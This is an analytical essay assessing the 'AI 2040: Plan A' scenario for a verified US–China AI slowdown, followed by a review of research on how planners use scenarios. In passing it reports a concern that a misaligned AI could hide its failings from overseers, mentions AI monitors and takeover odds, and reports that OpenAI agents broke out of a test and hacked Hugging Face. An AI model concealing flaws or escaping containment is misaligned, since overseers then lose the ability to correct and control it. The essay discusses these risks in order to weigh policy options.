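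AI 2040: Plan A relies on compute destruction to deal with this. Davidson sees three difficulties. Inspectors would have to notice cheating almost at once, since even a few days could be too slow. The other side would have to destroy the cheat's machines just as quickly, and its leaders would have to be willing to do it. He worries most about whether they would be willing. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to strike first, but Plan A needs a government to strike first, knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return. By the late 2030s, factories and robots would have to be destroyed too, and with them most of the economy. A president who wasn't sure that the other side had cheated would have a strong reason to delay.

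Kokotajlo describes compute destruction as a fail-safe, and says the deal could work without it, but with more risk. He argues that frightened governments might bomb each other's data centres anyway, and that machines built to be easy to destroy make a wider war less likely. Larsen welcomes a version of the plan that limits chips instead of software, which is close to Davidson's alternative. Davidson leans towards starting that way but isn't sure which is safer, and says he is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

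The more AI progress depends on computing power, the slower a secret project with few chips would be, but the more dangerous a sudden race would be if the plan broke down in 2040. AI 2040: Plan A therefore can't resolve both worries by changing its assumption about how much computing power matters.

### The Consortium makes good decisions

In 2031 a Chinese company in the story finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators think this is dangerous, but Chinese regulators don't. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too.

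*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this isn't a procedure. The plan explains in detail how each country could destroy the other's computing power, but it barely explains how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. A government would want to know this before signing. The critic also points out that the Consortium keeps making choices the scenario's authors approve of, such as when to pause, although nothing in its design makes those choices likely.

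One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better proposal. The author added that openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments muddled through the rest. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than the story's. A situation better than today's could still include several bad decisions, and in 2040 one might be enough to prevent a good outcome.

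Séb Krier of Google DeepMind made almost the opposite complaint, that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls this a misrepresentation. It makes a good case, at least about how the Consortium makes decisions, since the plan leaves nearly everything about that open.

### Ten years is enough for alignment

According to Hamamoto, Plan A estimates that it would allow about a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 if companies race. AI systems at the level of top experts would do most of this work in sealed data centres, monitored by AI systems from other companies. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that ten years of purely human research probably wouldn't be enough, but that a billion aligned AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, might plausibly finish in a few years.

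But AI systems that help with alignment research must already be aligned, or at least honest about their work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, expects people who use AI systems to work on alignment to converge on wrong answers and then press ahead. Kokotajlo himself acknowledges that a clever misaligned system could hide its failings until it was too late to correct them.

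AI 2040: Plan A offers two replies. Its early safety measures depend on containing AI systems, not on trusting them, and the pause can continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved. The second reply works only if the agreement holds. Topynate, another of the critics in Mowshowitz's round-up, notes that alignment has to be hard enough to justify Plan A and easy enough to solve before the agreement unravels. Nobody knows whether alignment's difficulty falls within that range. Soares still thinks an attempt at Plan A could help, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to halt AI development altogether.

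### People share the gains

Fees for computing power and robot permits pay for the citizen's dividend, which has to replace wages for most Americans as the employment rate falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. People outside the United States receive far less: an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, when each American gets about $1 million. "AI 2040: Plan A" says this isn't fair and calls it "a concession to political reality". The scenario may therefore be less positive for people outside the United States.

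In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) finds the scenario's economics so weak that he doubts the rest of it. According to Hamamoto, Pethokoukis thinks even 50% growth spread over five years would be extraordinary for a country as rich as the United States. *AI 2040: Plan A* says its exact numbers are uncertain but is confident that AI will transform the economy. Mowshowitz thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. He is right about the inspections and the pause, which don't depend on a boom, but the dividend does. Slow growth wouldn't matter much if it came from AI replacing few workers, because few people would then need the money. The scenario doesn't describe the dangerous case, in which most people lose their jobs and output grows only modestly.

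Power is harder to share than money. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that inspectors' access to data centres would make it technically easy for governments to read almost anything people do with AI. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the plan mainly regulates specialised chips, which can cost $40,000 each, so ordinary phones and laptops are unaffected. But the critic is worried about the data centres those devices connect to. One of the scenario's authors gave a better answer, saying that the plan would still work with much stronger privacy rules and that surveillance would probably be worse if countries raced. Another commenter then asked why China would agree to Plan A rather than the same plan without the privacy rules. The author had already accepted that governments might switch to a more authoritarian version, but asked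 whether every other plan had the same problem, which is probably true.

### The authors' odds

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, wrote a supplement, "Comparing Possible Plans". The table shows its figures as Hamamoto reported them on 4 October 2026. The two middle columns are Lifland's own estimates, assuming the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column is the range of odds that five of the authors gave to each plan actually happening.

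| Plan | AI doesn't take over | A great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects to gain time | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

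Lifland isn't at all confident in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. The supplement counts Plan S, an indefinite halt, under "Other" instead of scoring it. "AI 2040: Plan A" is sympathetic to a halt but predicts that it would collapse into another race within about a decade.

Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the late July interview gives different odds for Plan A, 5% to 20%. There is little evidence that the authors became gloomier between July and October. The higher July odds are for Plan A "or something like it", which covers more futures. The only recorded change was toward optimism, and it followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Lawfare interviewer said in August that Kokotajlo had responded by raising Plan A from 15% to 18% and cutting Plan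 D from 30% to 20%, and Kokotajlo didn't dispute it. Hamamoto's October article still lists him at 30% for Plan D, so the supplement probably hadn't been updated. The two ranges therefore seem to differ because of a broader definition and an old table, though the authors haven't explained the difference.

Multiplying 3% to 15% by 42% gives a chance of about 1% to 6% that governments adopt Plan A and a great future follows. This estimate is rough because it combines five people's odds of adoption with one person's estimate of the results.

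The chance of a great future by any of the listed plans is higher. Multiplying the midpoint of each plan's range of odds by the chance of a great future under that plan, then adding the results, gives (9% × 42%) + (11.5% × 25%) + (16.5% × 25%) + (15% × 20%) + (37.5% × 10%), or about 18%. The midpoints add up to 89.5%, so the sum leaves out any good that might come from a halt or some other plan. A midpoint can also differ from the average, as it does for Plan D, where the five authors' odds were 50%, 30%, 30%, 28% and 25%. Their midpoint is 37.5%, but their average is about 33%.

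Someone asking whether this particular story will come true, at least in outline, should use the 1% to 6% estimate, and someone asking how hopeful to be in general should use the 18%. On these numbers, Plan A contributes only about a fifth of the 18%. Plan D, which AI 2040 calls "atrocious", contributes almost exactly as much because it is much more likely to happen. A president deciding what to do should look instead at the difference between 42% and 10%.

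Some of the 42% in that comparison may be due to the governments rather than the plan, since countries able to agree on Plan A would probably handle AI better than average even without it. Estimates of how much the plan would help also differ. Kokotajlo gives only a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover in a race, while Ryan Greenblatt gives 55%. Every author's figure for Plan A is between 70% and 81%, so the plan adds at least 60 percentage points for Kokotajlo and at most 26 for Greenblatt.

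### A verdict on each criterion

AI 2040: Plan A makes clearer claims than most scenarios because it states what it recommends and what it predicts. A strict judge would still mark it down because it is hard to tell whether China's acceptance and the Consortium's good sense are predictions or hopes. A more lenient judge would say that the supplements address this and that any story has to pick one path.

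The evidence that the events could occur gets weaker as the scenario goes on. Counting chips and inspecting buildings have good precedents, while compute destruction and alignment research by a billion AI systems have only theory behind them. On balance, the first two years are sufficiently plausible and the rest is plausible on weak knowledge. Someone who thinks AI's recent results in mathematics will carry over to alignment could reasonably rate the late 2030s as more plausible.

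On internal consistency, the plan handles one common weakness well. Growth and the dividend give voters a continuing reason to keep the deal, even if its success makes it seem unnecessary. The threat to destroy computing power fits less well, because every year leaders would have more to lose by carrying it out, just as the danger it guards against grows. Two judges would probably disagree, as Davidson and Kokotajlo do, about whether leaders would carry out the threat.

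The timetable is the weak point when compared with outside evidence. AI 2040: Plan A places the proposal, the first inspections and most of the world's entry into the Consortium in 2029, which is faster than the arms treaties compared earlier. Readers who expect a real AI scare by then may accept this pace, since the first inspections are deliberately crude. Other readers will want to see monitoring equipment in use by 2028.

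An American president and Xi Jinping could start most of this if they wanted to, so its feasibility depends mainly on their motives. But some steps depend on other people. Kyle Corbitt, quoted by Mowshowitz, can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada is chosen because America can easily reach it. Mowshowitz thinks they would accept them for enough money.

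"AI 2040: Plan A" gives its own scenario a low probability, and nobody has a strong reason to put it much higher. The judges could disagree about how to interpret that. A probability of 3% to 15% would be a poor result for a forecast, but if the scenario is read as a proposal that no government has yet taken up, 15% would be remarkably high and 3% might still be worth some effort.

Bias could make the scenario seem either more or less plausible than it is. At 90 pages plus supplements, it is long enough that the description alone could make its ending feel likely. Lifland said of *AI 2027*, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible *given* its level of detail, and the same trade-off between detail and plausibility applies here. Marius Hobbhahn, another reader, first felt that too many unlikely things had to go right, then decided that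 this only showed how hard the problem was. He may have corrected a hasty reaction, or the long story may have made the ending feel more likely to him.

Anyone who judges Plan A by what governments normally do will tend to reject it for being strange. One commenter compared the doubts about it to asking in January 2020 whether Donald Trump would hand out large unemployment benefits because of Covid. The comparison is a good reason to keep the scenario on the list, but not to raise its odds, since most strange proposals never get a crisis that leads governments to adopt them. Both judges should be willing to reconsider if Washington and Beijing ever exchange lists of their large data centres.

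People who agree on every probability above could still disagree about whether the outcome is desirable, because that depends on what they fear most. The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent authoritarianism but still calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". Plan A argues that an uncontrolled race would be worse for both freedom and survival.

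## Decide what the scenario can be used for

A government that finds a scenario plausible still has to decide what, if anything, to do about it. Scenario planners have long claimed that working through plausible stories leads to better strategy. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) looked for experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgement and found three, all with students. Researchers have run more since, and the results support some uses of scenarios much better than others.

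### What the experiments found

Overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow. For example, a manager might be sure that next year's market share will be between 20% and 22%, and it turns out to be 17%. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, who studies business strategy, tested whether scenarios help with this. After using them, his MBA students gave wider ranges for things like profit margins and market share. He suggested that the method uses one bias to counter another. People believe detailed stories too easily, so detailed stories about unusual outcomes can make them less sure of the usual one. If he is right, people may believe a single hopeful story too easily without becoming less overconfident.

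His study had no control group, and a study with one seemed to find the opposite. In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), 186 students read one scenario, two or none, and then forecast things like world population over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made the students more confident, and two conflicting scenarios raised their confidence as much as one did. The two studies' results can both be true, since someone can give a wider range and also feel surer of it.

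Scenarios may also reduce framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same facts are presented as a gain or a loss. (A plan that saves 200 of 600 jobs sounds better than one that loses 400.) Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found less of this bias among 252 graduate management students who used scenarios. Scenarios also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated that quality themselves, and people who have just worked through an elaborate method may think well of the result.

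Phadnis and colleagues ran day-long workshops with experts at three American transport agencies, which wanted advice on real decisions about roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The experts included company executives and government planners. Each expert judged the proposed investments before seeing any scenario. Each group of 10 to 15 then spent the morning on one scenario, and in the afternoon everyone compared the results from all the scenarios. At two of the agencies, the experts judged the investments again after each stage.

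At the second agency, a seaport, about 70% of the judgements had changed by the end of the day, but average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%. Of the judgements that changed after the morning session, 63% became more favourable to an investment when the group had found it useful in its scenario, and 69% became less favourable when the group had found it wasteful. Experts who had started out certain changed only 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% overall.

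The third workshop tested whether scenarios make people keep their options open. Before it, 65% of the recommendations were for the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, compared with 50% afterwards. This workshop also had no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice, so some experts may have changed their answers simply because they were asked twice. Being asked twice wouldn't easily explain, however, why the changes at the seaport followed the scenario each group had read.

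The experiment closest to government policy is reported in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017). Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of uncertainty, apparently because its members paid more attention to the worst cases.

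*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) describes another experiment, in which scenarios made forecasts worse. The researchers showed 68 business students the past sales of six imaginary phones and tablets. Sales varied randomly around 125 units a week, so 125 was always the best forecast. Students without scenarios missed it by 17 units on average. Those who also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario missed it by 23 or 24, and were just as overconfident. They seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other. Similarly, someone who reads a hopeful and a gloomy AI scenario in the week of a medical breakthrough may believe the hopeful one and discount the gloomy one.

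These experiments show only what people tend to do when given scenarios. They can't show that plausibility checks make a scenario more useful, because none of them compared scenarios that passed such checks with scenarios that failed.

### From freight to AI

The transport workshops resemble AI policy in that both involve public money, long horizons and experts who disagree. But freight experts have spent their careers watching how ports and railways operate, while nobody has any experience of AGI. The port also had little influence over which of its scenarios came true, whereas a large government or AI company partly decides how AI turns out.

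Two of the findings suggest that scenarios will change fewer minds in AI than their writers hope. The experts who were already certain mostly kept their views, and many people in AI are certain. The other finding comes from *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), in which people played a business game they could win only by changing strategy partway through. Imagining several futures for the industry helped players make the switch, but it helped less if the old strategy had worked very well for them. The leading AI companies have done very well by building larger systems quickly, so scenarios may have less effect on them too.

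The benefits also came mostly from contrasting sets of scenarios, while people usually encounter positive AI scenarios one at a time. In the morning sessions, a single scenario shifted judgements towards whatever suited it, so that finding is the most likely to apply to positive AI scenarios.

### What a plausible scenario is worth

Suppose the health ministry can write a licensing law now, so that an AI doctor could start work as soon as one is good enough. If the free AI doctor arrives by 2036, the ministry gains 30 units of benefit, because patients can use it years earlier. If it doesn't, the ministry wastes 2 units of lawyers' and officials' time. If p is the probability of the scenario, the expected value of the law is 30p − 2(1 − p).

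At 10% this comes to 3 − 1.8, or +1.2, so the ministry should write the law. At 5% it comes to 1.5 − 1.9, or −0.4, so it shouldn't. The law breaks even at p = 2 ÷ (30 + 2), or 6.25%. A reasonable person could call the scenario plausible at either 5% or 10%, so knowing that it is plausible isn't enough to decide whether to write the law.

The same calculation applies to the ministry's earlier idea of halving the number of medical students. Suppose the cut would gain 20 units if the free AI doctor arrived and lose 100 if it didn't. It would break even if the probability of the doctor arriving were 100 ÷ 120, or about 83%. The scenario is as plausible as before, but it would have to be far more probable to justify this decision than the previous one.

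The calculation also shows how precise the probability needs to be. If the ministry can only say "between 5% and 20%", halving the student numbers is a bad idea throughout the range, and nobody needs to argue about it any further. The law is worth somewhere between −0.4 and +4.4, so a better estimate might be worth having, though the possible loss is small. (Expected values suit losses the ministry could easily absorb. It might reasonably refuse a bet with a positive expected value if losing would leave the country without doctors.)

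### When the probability depends on the decision

The ministry of one small country can treat the 10% as given, but a group of rich countries can't, because the free AI doctor may depend on whether they pay for the computing. Suppose the good outcome is worth 1,000 units to them, and funding the programme costs 20 units and raises the chance of that outcome from 4% to 10%. The increase of 6 percentage points is worth 60 units, so the net gain is 40.

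Suppose instead that companies would probably give the service away anyway, and the money would raise the chance from 60% to 61%. The programme then adds 10 units and costs 20. So the countries should pay only in the first case, even though the scenario stays improbable there. The decision depends on how much the action changes the probability, and in this example the change has to be at least 2 percentage points.

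*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, recommends building forecasts around questions of this kind, such as how timelines would change under different investments or diplomatic strategies. As with the estimates for Plan A, part of the predicted improvement may come from governments being competent enough to act, rather than from the money itself.

Publishing a scenario can also change how likely it is. Rich countries might read about the free AI doctor and decide to pay for it. Or each might assume the others will pay, in which case the chance falls back to 4%.

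### Test a policy in several worlds

The safest use of a positive scenario is as one of several worlds in which to test a policy. Planners call this wind tunnelling, after the way engineers test model aircraft. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *ECSP Scenario Planning Toolkit 2023* (2023) suggests it for new fishing regulations, with groups discussing how each option would play out in scenarios they have already written. For the health ministry, with invented values, the result might look like this:

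| Policy | Free AI doctor | Good AI doctor for those who pay | Most countries ban AI doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the number of medical students | +20 | −30 | −100 |
| Train nurses to work with AI | +12 | +15 | −3 |
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who looked only at the positive scenario would halve the number of students. Training nurses does a little worse than this cut in the positive scenario, but it does well in the second scenario and loses little in the third. The ministry can see this without agreeing on how likely each scenario is.

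With AI, the number of possible worlds quickly becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI risk, describes one study of European competition law whose five factors produced 486 combinations, and another study whose 14 factors produced more than 15 million. The first study tested the law against each factor separately instead of against the combinations. This can mislead, because the best outcome for one factor can depend on another. Someone considering each factor separately might prefer later AGI and easy alignment, but if alignment is easy, they might want AGI sooner.

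Another way to reduce the number is to start with how a policy could fail. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) studies scenario discovery, a technique that defines a scenario as a set of conditions in which a proposed policy misses its goal. An analyst simulates the policy in many possible futures, marks the failures and uses software to look for what they have in common. The nurse-training policy, for example, might fail mostly in futures where half the villages have no reliable internet. The analyst can then identify what would make a hopeful story fail without having to decide whether the story is believable.

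### Turn the story into forecasts

Forecasters are good at precise, short-term questions, but scenarios are usually vague and long-term. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Scoblic and Tetlock write that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing on events three to five years away, so asking them directly about 2050 is no use. To connect forecasting with scenarios, they recommend writing a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario, whose answers would be early signs of whether it is coming about.

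Each question has to pass the clairvoyance test, which means a clairvoyant could answer it without asking for clarification. "Will AI transform medicine?" is too vague to pass, but a clairvoyant could answer "On 31 December 2028, will at least ten countries let an AI system prescribe antibiotics without a doctor's approval?" The cluster should also contain questions that could count against the scenario, such as whether any country withdraws an AI doctor's licence after patients die.

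Scoblic and Tetlock used the example of "Triumphant China", a RAND scenario set in 2050. One of their questions was whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. It grew by about 5%, which is a small piece of evidence against the scenario, available 27 years before the date it describes.

A signpost is more informative the more its likely result depends on whether the scenario is on course. For example, the ministry might give the free AI doctor a 10% chance, and think the ten-country question has an 80% chance of a yes if the scenario is on course and 20% if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a yes raises the scenario's probability to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. A no lowers it to about 2.7%, which is below the 6.25% at which the licensing law breaks even. A question about whether AI will beat doctors in written exams is much less informative. If a yes is 99% likely in the free-doctor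 world and 95% likely otherwise, it raises the probability only from 10% to 10.4%.

The ministry can also revise the scenario's probability before 2028. On these numbers, the question starts with a 26% chance of a yes. If good forecasters raise that to 50% next spring, the scenario's probability should rise to about 17%. Scoblic and Tetlock consider this early warning the method's main advantage over ordinary lists of signposts, which give no information until something happens. *Future Indices* describes a trial of a simplified version, in which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used its forecasting platform, Foretell, to combine forecasts of many small measures into a view of larger scenarios.

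Signposts may settle less about AI than one would like. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't, and looked for questions whose answers would reduce their disagreement. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe, and the best questions with answers due by 2030 would be expected to close about one point of that gap. Much of the disagreement was about what happens after AI becomes very powerful, and no event before then is likely to resolve that. Early signposts may also do little to settle disagreement about a positive scenario set in 2040.

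Someone also has to act when a signpost appears. The RAND report, published in 2026, suggests reassessing plans for slow AI progress once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks by themselves. Later that year, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI had translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. An engineer supervised that work, so it is debatable whether the AI did it by itself, but a government that adopted RAND's trigger should at least be meeting to reassess its plans.

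### The Metaculus workshop

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute combined scenarios with forecasting to study AI policy. About 20 forecasters and AI specialists spent two days on four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI improved and how much companies and countries cooperated. They identified about 20 developments that would make one scenario or another more likely, matched them with policies, and forecast the policies' effects.

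*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that two policies looked most promising for reducing risk. One was to restrict the requests that outside software can send to a company's AI system, so that nobody can use it to set off a cycle of self-improvement. The other was to control exports of the models themselves, though this might hamper open-source projects. Participants thought the American government was unlikely to take meaningful action soon.

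Two forecasts estimated the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. The medians were 51% and 68%, with the lower figure presumably applying if governments restrict AI hardware. This comparison is useful because it estimates the effect of a policy. But fewer leading organisations could make an agreement easier or concentrate power dangerously, and the forecasts don't show which. Only five or six people answered each question, so the 17-point difference could also be much smaller in a larger group.

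The stories were at least as useful as the numbers. In one of Metaculus's stories, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads to a treaty that bans very large training runs. China resists at first but signs in return for access to AI chips. The story dated OpenAI's release of GPT-5 to mid-2025, which was almost exactly right. It also put China at least five years behind, without a model as good as GPT-4 by the time of the pause. By 2026, one critic of Plan A put the American lead at perhaps eight months. A reader who had marked China's weakness as a critical assumption would have known well before then that this part of the story needed rewriting, since a country that close behind has less reason to accept the deal.

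Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes a later project of the same kind, which published two hopeful futures for 2035. One is built on AI tools that stop short of AGI and the other on decentralised, defensive technology. Metaculus then opened forecasting questions on the main milestones in each. More people who write positive scenarios could do this, since it takes little effort and lets strangers make forecasts that disagree with theirs.

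### Start the slow work

A positive scenario can show what somebody has to begin now. Planners take the ending as given and work backwards, which they call backcasting. This reveals steps and deadlines that a sentence like "regulators approve the service" leaves out. Suppose the free AI doctor starts work in 2034. The regulator needs two years to test it. Before that, parliament needs two years to let the regulator license something that isn't a person, and officials need a year to draft the bill. So drafting has to start in 2029, possibly before anyone has built an AI doctor worth licensing.

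Work is most worth starting early if it takes a long time, costs little and helps in more than one scenario. Developing equipment for inspecting data centres is a good example, since both Plan A and the treaty in the workshop's blackmail story need such equipment.

### How planners misuse hopeful scenarios

The most direct mistake is to plan for only one scenario. A ministry that has read only about the free AI doctor will find reasons to close medical schools, much as the freight experts came to favour whatever suited the scenario they had spent the morning on. Adding a worst case isn't always enough, as the phone-sales experiment showed. Besides reading about other scenarios, the ministry has to work out what it would do in them.

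People also treat a vision as a forecast. They did this with the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5, though its developers never gave it a probability. The Foresight Institute says its two futures are neither predictions nor endorsements, but a summary written for a minister may well omit this. Even a real forecast goes out of date once it is written into a story. The AI Futures Project planned in 2026 to update its timelines every quarter, and it shortened them within three months of publishing a new forecasting model, but the year in the title of *AI 2027* will stay the same.

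Hope can also become an excuse for doing nothing. If people don't build clinics in the villages because they expect the free AI doctor soon, there is a 90% chance, on the earlier numbers, that the villages will have neither. The excuse is worse when the good outcome depends on the work that people are putting off. A government that delays safety rules because alignment succeeds in a scenario may be removing one of the reasons for that success.

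A company can appear to plan carefully while choosing scenarios that make it look good. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of 24 large Australian companies that report on how they would fare in different climate scenarios. Most gave little detail about how they had built the scenarios or how the results had affected their strategy. Their assumptions varied so much that investors couldn't easily compare them, which left room for a company to choose a flattering future. If governments ever require AI companies to publish scenarios, they should probably specify some of the scenarios themselves.

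### What officials do with scenarios

There is little good evidence that AI scenarios change policy. The best-known case is *AI 2027*. In May 2025 JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. In the story's "race" ending, competition with China leads to AI that kills nearly everyone. But Vance worried in the same interview that if America paused, China might not, and two months later the administration published an AI plan called "Winning the Race". The vice-president had read the scenario, but the government did not adopt the policy it was meant to encourage. It may have strengthened the case for racing, since a story in which China is two months behind can persuade readers that America should hurry.

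RAND's researchers thank Daniel Kokotajlo for comments on their report, which recommends that agencies plan for very fast AI progress among other contingencies. This is weak evidence that he influenced the report, because they also thank Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology.

Older stories have had clearer effects. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, the president asked his top general whether this could really happen, and the general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than that. Fifteen months after the film, Reagan signed the first presidential directive on computer security. Asking specialists who know the actual systems whether a scenario could happen is a good way for a government to use it, whether or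 not it is plausible.

A scenario can also influence an organisation slowly, even after its leaders reject it. NASA's leaders rejected the private-spaceflight scenarios in 2006, but one of the scenarios had described the space centre as an "integrator" that would connect NASA with companies and other countries. Chermack and colleagues report that this idea caught on during and after the retreat, and that alliances with industry and a new post of chief technologist followed. The research was led by someone with more than three decades at NASA, who was well placed to see this but can't show what would have happened without the scenario. NASA would have needed partnerships anyway once SpaceX was flying.

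### Who gains from a hopeful story

People can learn from a scenario of an ideal future by studying how the world might get there, as Shell's own managers did with the "three-miracles" scenario. This is the best reply to the complaint that there is nothing to learn from such a future.

Positive scenarios also have a practical use. Convergence Analysis points out that it is easier to design a strategy that reaches one outcome than one that avoids a whole set of them, yet researchers have published much less about how AI could go well than about how it could end in disaster. The group calls descriptions of success "theories of victory" and thinks they should be plausible, sustainable and able to guide action. Many hopeful stories overlook sustainability. If a scenario ends with a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A good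 ending therefore has to include a reason why the risk keeps falling.

The case against using a hopeful scenario is that it can make its author look trustworthy. Avagyan, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Scenario Presentation in the Selection of Innovation Projects*, studied teams that pitch new projects with a best case and a worst case for the money they will bring in. When the two cases were close together, decision-makers had more confidence in the team's expertise and were more likely to choose an ambitious project over a routine one. A narrow range can come from real knowledge, but anyone can produce one by leaving out the bad outcomes. An AI company or an investor who wants lighter regulation benefits from the same effect when the worst case they present is that cures arrive five years late.

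One way to check such a scenario is to see what its author would have to do. In some hopeful scenarios, regulators speed up, hospitals reorganise and workers retrain, while the company that published the scenario carries on as before. A scenario is more credible if the company commits to something costly, such as delaying a product until outside inspectors have tested it, and gives a date by which anyone can check that it has done so.
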